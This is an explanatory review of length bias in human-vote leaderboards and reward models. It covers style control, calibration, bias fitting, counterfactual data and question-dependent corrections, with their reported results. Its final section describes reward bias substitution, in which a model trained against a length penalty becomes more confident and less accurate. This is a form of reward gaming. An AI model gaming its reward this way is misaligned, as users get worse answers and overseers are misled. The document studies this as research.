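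Length can confound estimates of how another feature of an answer affects votes. Suppose researchers want to know whether people vote for answers because they are accurate. If answers that cover more ground tend to be both longer and more accurate, and voters like length, accuracy will seem to affect votes more than it does unless the researchers control for length.

The adjusted ranking can be wrong even when the models are picked at random, because the lengths of their answers aren't assigned at random. The adjusted figure is a controlled direct effect only if nothing outside the regression influences both the length of an answer and its chance of winning. LMSYS gives an example that breaks this condition. On a reasoning question, a model that explains its steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. The regression includes length but no measure of reasoning, so it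 attributes the benefit of the reasoning to length.

Adding a measure of correctness to the regression wouldn't simply fix this. The model's reasoning made the answer correct, so controlling for correctness would remove credit for being right from the model's estimated strength. The result would show which model people prefer when both answers are equally long and equally correct, which is probably not what a user choosing a model wants to know.

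Many current models do much of their reasoning in a separate passage before the answer. If a leaderboard excludes that passage when it measures length, the link between reasoning and length weakens but remains, because a derivation or check that the reader needs can still make the answer longer.

### How the adjustment can penalise useful detail

Suppose a judge ignores length and prefers whichever answer is more accurate. A model answers 800 questions, and on half of them it works through the problem in its answer, which makes those answers twice as long as the baseline's.

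| Questions | Length compared with the baseline | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 simple questions | The same | 50% |
| 400 questions that need reasoning | Twice as long | 80% |
| All 800 | | 65% |

Without an instruction term or regularisation, the regression fits these results perfectly with a model term of zero and a positive length coefficient. The length-controlled win rate is then 50%, which removes the model's whole advantage even though the judge never responded to length.

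Whether 50% is wrong depends on how the answers are made equally long. If the model kept its conclusions and only left out the working, it would still win 80% of the comparisons on reasoning questions, and 65% overall. If it had to stop reasoning, it might lose its advantage, and 50% could be right. The data can't show which would happen, because they contain no short answers to the reasoning questions.

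AlpacaEval's instruction term would help if the baseline did badly against most models on the reasoning questions, because the regression could then attribute some of the wins to the questions, but it wouldn't help much if only this model reasoned well.

The same problem can also benefit a model. Suppose the model rambles on questions it can't answer, so it wins 50% of comparisons at equal length but only 30% when its answer is longer. If each kind makes up half the total, its raw win rate is 40%. The regression estimates a negative length coefficient, attributes the extra losses to length, and raises the controlled win rate to 50%. Arena uses a single coefficient for all models, so one model's tendencies would have less influence on the estimate, but a tendency that most models share would still distort it.

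A single coefficient for length also ignores differences between kinds of question. If people preferred longer answers on open-ended questions but not on factual ones, a regression that combined the two would estimate an effect somewhere in between. The adjustment would then lower a model's score for giving longer answers to factual questions, even though their length hadn't helped it.

Both formulas depend only on the difference in length between the two answers, so neither specifies what length the answers should share. They give the same prediction for two 40-word answers as for two 900-word answers, but the winner can depend on that shared length, as with the egg question.

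### Are adjusted rankings better?

Zilinskas and colleagues looked at how much style control changes Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses it by default. In the 27 July 2026 rankings, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Finding the adjusted order more plausible because you already think GPT-5.3 is the better model isn't independent evidence for that order.

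They therefore compared Compar:IA's rankings, calculated from the votes in their study, with benchmarks that don't use votes. The table shows the rank correlations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and "full control" means control for length, formatting and language.

| Benchmark | Models compared | No control | Formatting only | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
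| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Full control gave a lower correlation than no control on six of the seven benchmarks. We would expect this if more capable models write fuller answers and the adjustment removes some of the credit for them. But most of the comparisons involve few models, and the differences between formatting control and no control were all small enough to be due to chance. Full control also adjusts for vocabulary and sentence structure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of controlling for length. Many of the benchmarks use difficult technical problems, and solving those is only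 part of what makes an answer useful.

These results don't contradict those of Dubois and colleagues, who corrected a language model's verdicts and compared the result with human votes. Zilinskas and colleagues corrected the human votes themselves and compared the result with benchmark scores. Correcting for length could bring a judge's verdicts closer to human votes without bringing human votes closer to a measure of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

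*RSI Arena* shows why both adjusted and unadjusted ratings are useful. In the first round, NVIDIA's model had a rating of 1,182 without style control and the best agent-trained model had 1,161. With style control they were level in the first round, at 1,094 and 1,095, and nearly level in the second, at 1,054 and 1,061. But in 65 extra direct comparisons between the two second-round competitors, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the other 18 times. The unadjusted rating is the right one for finding out which model people prefer as it is. The adjusted rating suggests that NVIDIA's lead was tied to length and formatting, but it doesn't show whether the extra material was useful.

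Another model in the same study, trained by the agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved greatly after it started writing longer answers. Its median answer length rose from 61 tokens to 508 after training on the votes. Without style control, its rating rose by 305 points, from 386 behind NVIDIA's to 81 behind. With style control, it rose by 172 points, so more than half the improvement remained after the adjustment.

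Some of that is probably a real improvement in content, since 61 tokens is too short for a good answer to many questions. But the adjustment may be too small for such a large change in length. Huang and colleagues also estimated the coefficients separately for each round, so the two ratings were adjusted with different coefficients.

### Current practice and the promised trials

Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-controlled view by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, released in December 2025, made the code for the calculation public. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because features such as style are easy to add to it, according to its *FAQ*.

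According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made an exception in August 2025 for models that search the web. It switched their leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there. This supports the concern that one set of coefficients may not suit every kind of question.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, in which an ordinary chat turns into a contest between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been using, so Arena added a term to the regression for each tendency. Adjusting for position is much safer than adjusting for length, because a model's ability doesn't affect which side of the screen its answer appears on. The adjustment therefore doesn't remove real differences in quality.

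When LMSYS introduced style control, it said it hoped to run randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting. Arena doesn't appear to have published any. The April 2025 analysis of tone was observational. No such trial appears in the changelog between July 2025 and late October 2026, or in Arena's research posts from November 2025 to November 2026. In June 2026, Arena introduced a method for ranking AI agents that is designed to measure the causal effects of an agent's components, not of answer length.

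A trial could show voters a shortened version of one answer in a random half of comparisons. Question difficulty and the model's reasoning would then be the same on average in both halves, so neither could explain a difference in the votes. Zilinskas and colleagues also call for an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. The shortened answers would still have to keep the same content, which is as hard to ensure here as in any other test that rewrites answers.

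In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account. Arena wrote in the announcement that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because good communication matters in a chat. It was more worried that an attractive answer can hide errors, which is one of the problems style control is supposed to address. To measure this problem, the new method extracts factual claims from the answers and checks them. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* contrasts this with style control, which only estimates how much presentation influenced the votes.

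Checking facts can lower the score of a long answer that wins despite its mistakes, without penalizing a long answer that is correct. It doesn't catch padding that is true but useless, because every claim would pass the check.

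## What do attempts to remove the preference from reward models show?

Every correction for length assumes something about the form of the bias, so its results are evidence about that assumption. For instance, a developer who subtracts a fixed number of points per word assumes that the bias grows linearly with length and is the same for every question. Most corrections also assume that a reward model's scores should not correlate with length. If better answers are often longer, this assumption is wrong, and removing the correlation also removes some of the credit for quality.

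### Early attempts to split the score

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, assumed that length is one of the easiest patterns to learn. They trained a large model and a much smaller one together on the same human preferences. They added random noise to the numerical representation of the small model's input text, which obscured the meaning. Training combined the two models' scores to predict each human choice, so it pushed the large model less toward patterns the small one had already captured. They then discarded the small model. But nothing in the training restricted the small model to length, so it may have captured other simple patterns too, including useful ones.

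Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, targeted length explicitly. Their reward model gives each answer a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict the human choice, and training also minimises

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $L$ is the number of tokens. This pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a perfect one. Developers then use only the quality score to train other models.

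This kind of correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a model gives 2 points to every 100-word answer, 6 to every 200-word answer and 2 to every 300-word answer, the correlation is zero, although length completely determines the score.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that the score $r$ of an answer $x$ is the sum of the score it deserves, $r^*$, and a bias $b$ that depends only on its length:

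$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\text{length of } x)$$

They estimate $b$ as the average score of answers of about the same length, and subtract it from each answer's score. If answers of about 100 words average 4.0 points and answers of about 200 words average 6.0, they subtract 4.0 from the score of each 100-word answer and 6.0 from the score of each 200-word answer.

| Answer | Original score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
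|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 200 words | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |

The correction changes the winner from the longer answer to the shorter one. A refined version of the method fits a short line around each length, giving the most weight to answers closest to that length, so the estimated bias can follow a curve.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, where a model picks the better answer in each of 2,985 pairs. The largest average gain, 3.11 points, came from applying a simple length penalty and then calibrating the result. Calibration alone gained 2.93 points and the penalty alone 2.18. Calibration also cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.293 to 0.023.

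RewardBench is a favourable test for this kind of correction, because always picking the shorter answer scores 60% overall and 90% in the harder of its two chat categories. A correction could therefore gain points just by making a model favour short answers. Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of 1 removes the estimated bias, and a larger one creates a preference for brevity. The largest average gain for calibration alone, 3.14 points, came at 1.4. They conclude that the ideal correlation between reward and length on this benchmark is slightly negative, so the gains don't show that zero is the right target in general.

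### Why zero correlation can be the wrong target

The naive estimate of length's effect is the difference between the average scores at two lengths, but that difference also includes any difference in quality. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that deserved scores are, on average, the same at every length. Evaluators A and B from the earlier example show what happens when that assumption is wrong. A adds 2 to the score for each correct point in the answer, and B adds 0.04 for each word. Here, the bias is estimated from only the first two kinds of answer in the table.

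| Answer | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 2 correct points | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 words, 4 correct points | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 words, 2 correct points | 4 | −4 | 8 | 0 |

The correction is right for B, whose scores reflected only a preference for length. A had no length bias by the fixed-content standard, but now it does, because adding 100 words with no new content lowers the score by 4 points. A also no longer distinguishes between the answer with two correct points and the one with four. It now rewards density, meaning how much an answer contains compared with what is usual for its length.

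In general, a correction that eliminates the correlation between length and score removes the credit longer responses earn for better content, along with the effect of length itself. Lengths and scores alone aren't enough to separate the two, so fitting them more accurately doesn't help.

Huang and colleagues recognise that their assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt, and suggest adjusting the constant when a developer knows roughly what the correlation should be. This adjustment requires a separate source of information about quality.

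### Fitting a curve to the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the relationship between length and reward score instead of assuming a straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a tiny network, with about 6,400 adjustable values, to predict that model's scores from length alone. They then train the reward model further to match human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the tiny network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks so that the tiny one can follow the bias as it changes.

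The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. If the whole curve were bias, a fixed penalty per word would correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 human preferences from a dialogue dataset, starting from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The table splits the reward models' accuracy on other examples by whether people had chosen the longer or shorter answer. "Separate scores" is the method from *ODIN*.

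| Method | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Qwen, all | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| Separate scores | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

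Bias fitting reduced the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma, with little change in overall accuracy. The reward models could therefore predict human choices about as well without most of their association with length.

But accuracy fell by 7 points for Qwen and 12 for Gemma on the pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't a loss of ability, because a model can get all of these pairs right just by always picking the longer answer. That must explain some of the fall, but people may also have chosen some of these answers because they were more complete, and the correction may have removed credit for that.

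The researchers then used the Qwen reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each question. Bias fitting raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%. Fitting a straight line instead raised it to 71.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the curve. Fitting a polynomial, which can also curve, lowered it to 67.1%. The evidence that the relationship is curved therefore comes mainly from the shape of the fit rather than from higher win rates.

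Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero. They point out that people often prefer thorough explanations to brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for a long answer.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) assumes a much simpler form of bias. It reduces length to a yes-or-no label for whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. An answer that is five words longer is therefore treated the same as one that is 500 words longer, which fits poorly with the steady rise that Zhao and colleagues found among short answers.

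### Adding the missing answers

A developer can separate length from quality by adding answers whose quality doesn't rise with their length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of counterfactual pair. In one, the rewrite keeps the content similar but changes the length by adding or removing filler and repeated sentences. In the other, it keeps the length similar but changes the content by removing details or substituting other information.

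Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, and generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs. A classifier checked whether the content had stayed the same or changed as intended. A reward model then compared the original answers and repeated each comparison with one answer changed in length. If the ranking reversed in more than half of these repeats, they labelled the original pair as biased. They labelled 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%) this way.

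The sample behind that figure contained only pairs where the longer answer was preferred, so the figure doesn't estimate how often reward models are biased in general. It also lacks a baseline for how often verdicts reverse after rewrites that don't change the length.

The new training data came from the labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, but scored B higher once the rewriter had cut A to B's length. The new example labels B as better than the shortened A. Another example labels A as better than a version of A with the same length but worse content. The full set contains 412,286 examples.

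The first kind of example has a weakness because its label comes from the reward model's reversed preference, not from a person who compared B with the shortened A. Kim and colleagues assume that a preference between answers of about the same length reflects content. But if shortening A removed a useful fact or left clumsy prose, that damage could have caused the reversal. The new example would then teach the model that B was the better answer all along.

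The table shows the results for reward models based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model from 2023. The last column covers pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Accuracy when people chose the much shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| Separate scores | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Further training on counterfactual data | 50.6% | 49.3% |

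When people chose the much shorter answer, the ordinary model chose the longer one about three-quarters of the time. Retraining on the new data largely removed this preference for longer answers. But random guessing would score about 50% in both columns, so the table doesn't show that the retrained model learned to recognise better answers.

The next stage gives some evidence that the retrained reward model can recognise quality. Kim and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, then compared the results with Llama-2-7B-chat, another old model. The language model trained with the retrained reward model gave answers 45% shorter than the one trained with the standard reward model, yet its ordinary win rate was higher, at 32.6% rather than 28.5%.

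### Turning length into an instruction

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested whether reward models use the question at all. They replaced each question with the words "empty prompt" or with a question from another example. One model, based on Qwen2-1.5B, agreed with the recorded human choice 63.9% of the time with the right question, 64.1% with the empty prompt and 64.4% with the wrong question. Across six models, replacing the question left the preferred answer unchanged in at least 85% of cases.

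A preference for length could explain this, since people chose the longer answer in 59.8% of the pairs. A preference for fluent or well-organised text could also explain it, because readers can recognise those qualities without knowing the question.

Cai and colleagues suspected that reward models pick up length as a cue without learning to treat it as separate from quality. They teach length explicitly, as a requirement that an answer can meet or break. Their method compares scores for the same answer under two versions of a question, which avoids the off-target changes that rewriting an answer can introduce. For example, a 120-word answer to the egg question should score higher for the plain question than for the same question with a 50-word limit.

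The training data combine the ordinary preferences with two new kinds of comparison. If $y_w$ is the answer people chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, the reward model learns that

$$R(x, y_w) > R(x + \text{a limit that } y_w \text{ breaks},\; y_w)$$

$$R(x + \text{a limit that } y_l \text{ meets},\; y_l) > R(x, y_l)$$

The result was tested on two GPT-4o rewrites of each test pair, one with the better answer longer and one with it shorter. A model that always picked the longer answer would therefore be right half the time. The table shows accuracy on these pairs.

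| Starting model | Ordinary training | Separate scores | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers also rewrote the chosen answers at three lengths with the same meaning. Scores from the ordinary reward models rose with length, while those from the response-conditioned models stayed much more stable. This test isolates the effect of length better than a correlation does, although the rewriting could also have changed other features of the answers.

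The results are good, but the reason for them is less certain. In the new comparisons, every answer that breaks its length limit is one that people chose, and every answer that meets its limit is one that people rejected. A reward model could therefore get the comparisons right without checking length, by recognising which answers are good and scoring those higher for the plain question than for the question with a limit, and bad answers lower. The extra data may have improved its judgment of quality directly, in which case the gain wouldn't show that learning about length helped.

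Cai and colleagues found that training needed both kinds of comparison. With only one kind, all the models they tested had an accuracy between 50% and 59% on the rewritten pairs. This result is consistent with both explanations, because a model trained on one kind can succeed by always penalising a length limit or always rewarding one. Adding chosen answers that meet a limit and rejected answers that break one would help to distinguish the explanations.

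Unlike methods that minimise the correlation between scores and length, counterfactual data and response-conditioned training don't require the two to be unrelated, so a long answer can in principle still score well for its content. Whether it does depends on how well the training examples separate content from length.

### Keeping the preference where a question needs detail

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that reward models should keep some preference for length. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject may want more detail than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model therefore has separate quality and length scores, but it adds them back together with a weight $w$ that depends on the question:

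$$R(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

They compared this adaptive method with ordinary training, separate scores, and training on balanced data, in which longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. They trained the models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, the dataset of general questions that Singhal and colleagues also used.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Error rate, longer chosen | Error rate, shorter chosen |
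|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Separate scores | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balanced data and separate scores brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero but reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 points. This supports the objection that uniform corrections remove something useful. However, accuracy here measures agreement with human choices, and people may have chosen some answers for their length alone, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models judge quality less well.

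The adaptive method's correlation was even closer to zero, yet it still made fewer errors when people had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. A model can therefore respond substantially to length even when the overall correlation is zero, for instance if it favours longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others.

Bu and colleagues call the pairs where people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and the rest "length-neutral". These labels depend on which answer people chose, not on what the question required, so the error rates can't show that the model identified questions that needed detail. A separate analysis of forum posts about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice is more relevant. Across these subjects, the adaptive model's reliance on length tracked the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than the other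 models' did. This is evidence that the model matches people's preferences, which may also be biased.

The gain in accuracy also didn't carry over to other starting models. Ordinary training was more accurate than the adaptive method with Llama-3-8B (64.5% against 63.3%) and slightly more accurate with Vicuna-13B (63.3% against 62.9%). On two other datasets, the adaptive method did better than ordinary training on one and worse on the other. It beat balanced data and separate scores in all four cases, so for developers who correct for length, the results favour a correction that depends on the question.

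Bu and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained with the adaptive method won 37% of comparisons against the one trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 28%. Its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens against 261, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The model trained with separate scores won 28% and lost 31%, with answers averaging 206 tokens. These two methods are harder to compare with each other, because the adaptive model wrote longer answers.

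### What a successful correction proves

Calibration subtracts a function of length from a reward model's scores and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the adjusted scores agree better with an independent standard of quality, the original scores must have contained something that varied with length and made them worse by that standard. Evaluator A's scores would have got worse, so an improvement is evidence that the model was not responding only to quality. But the model could have been responding to headings, a formal tone or anything else that usually comes with length, rather than to length itself.

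Retraining gives weaker evidence about the original model. If a retrained model ignores padding, that shows the new training can produce this result, but the original may have favoured long answers for a reason other than the one the researchers assumed, as with Cai and colleagues' length limits.

A correction's success is also weaker evidence when the benchmark makes the same assumption as the correction. Length-controlled win rates, like the correction, can remove credit for better content, so a good score doesn't show that the advantage of longer answers was undeserved. The table compares win rates with and without length control in experiments that report both. Each row shows the change from the ordinary reward model to the corrected one.

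| Experiment | Change in answer length | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data, reinforcement learning | −45% | 28.5% to 32.6% | 19.0% to 37.2% |
| Bias fitting, best of eight answers | −15% | 73.8% to 76.4% | 68.3% to 72.6% |
| Bias fitting, reinforcement learning | −22% | 72.7% to 75.9% | 58.8% to 67.4% |

The length-controlled gains are larger in every row, and more than four times as large in the first. The ordinary gains are more persuasive because they include no adjustment in favour of shorter answers. The corrected reward models led to shorter answers that won more often, so these judges probably gave little weight to the extra length that the ordinary reward models encouraged.

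Huang and colleagues' tests show that whether a correction counts as a success can depend on the standard used. They ranked 184 language models with eight reward models, before and after calibration, and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Calibration raised the correlation with Arena's length-adjusted ranking for all eight reward models, but it raised the correlation with Arena's ordinary ranking for only six. For the other two, the correlation fell from 0.905 to 0.882 and from 0.868 to 0.822. Calibration may have lowered these correlations by removing a human bias or by removing credit for useful content.

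### What happens when a model trains on the corrected score

A correction estimated on one set of answers may not work on another. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separated verbose from concise maths solutions, the correlation between length and reward on a broader benchmark didn't change significantly in three of their five reward models.

Training makes this problem worse, because a language model that learns from a corrected score starts to write different answers from those used to estimate the correction. It may also find something else that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and produced an example with a simple length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of

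$$R(x,y) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

and set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change.

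This correction would have passed a test that measured only length. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much. This holds even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the difference appears only in what the trained model later writes.

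A survey of 30 published corrections for various biases found too little reported evidence to establish that any of them worked. It recommends using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.
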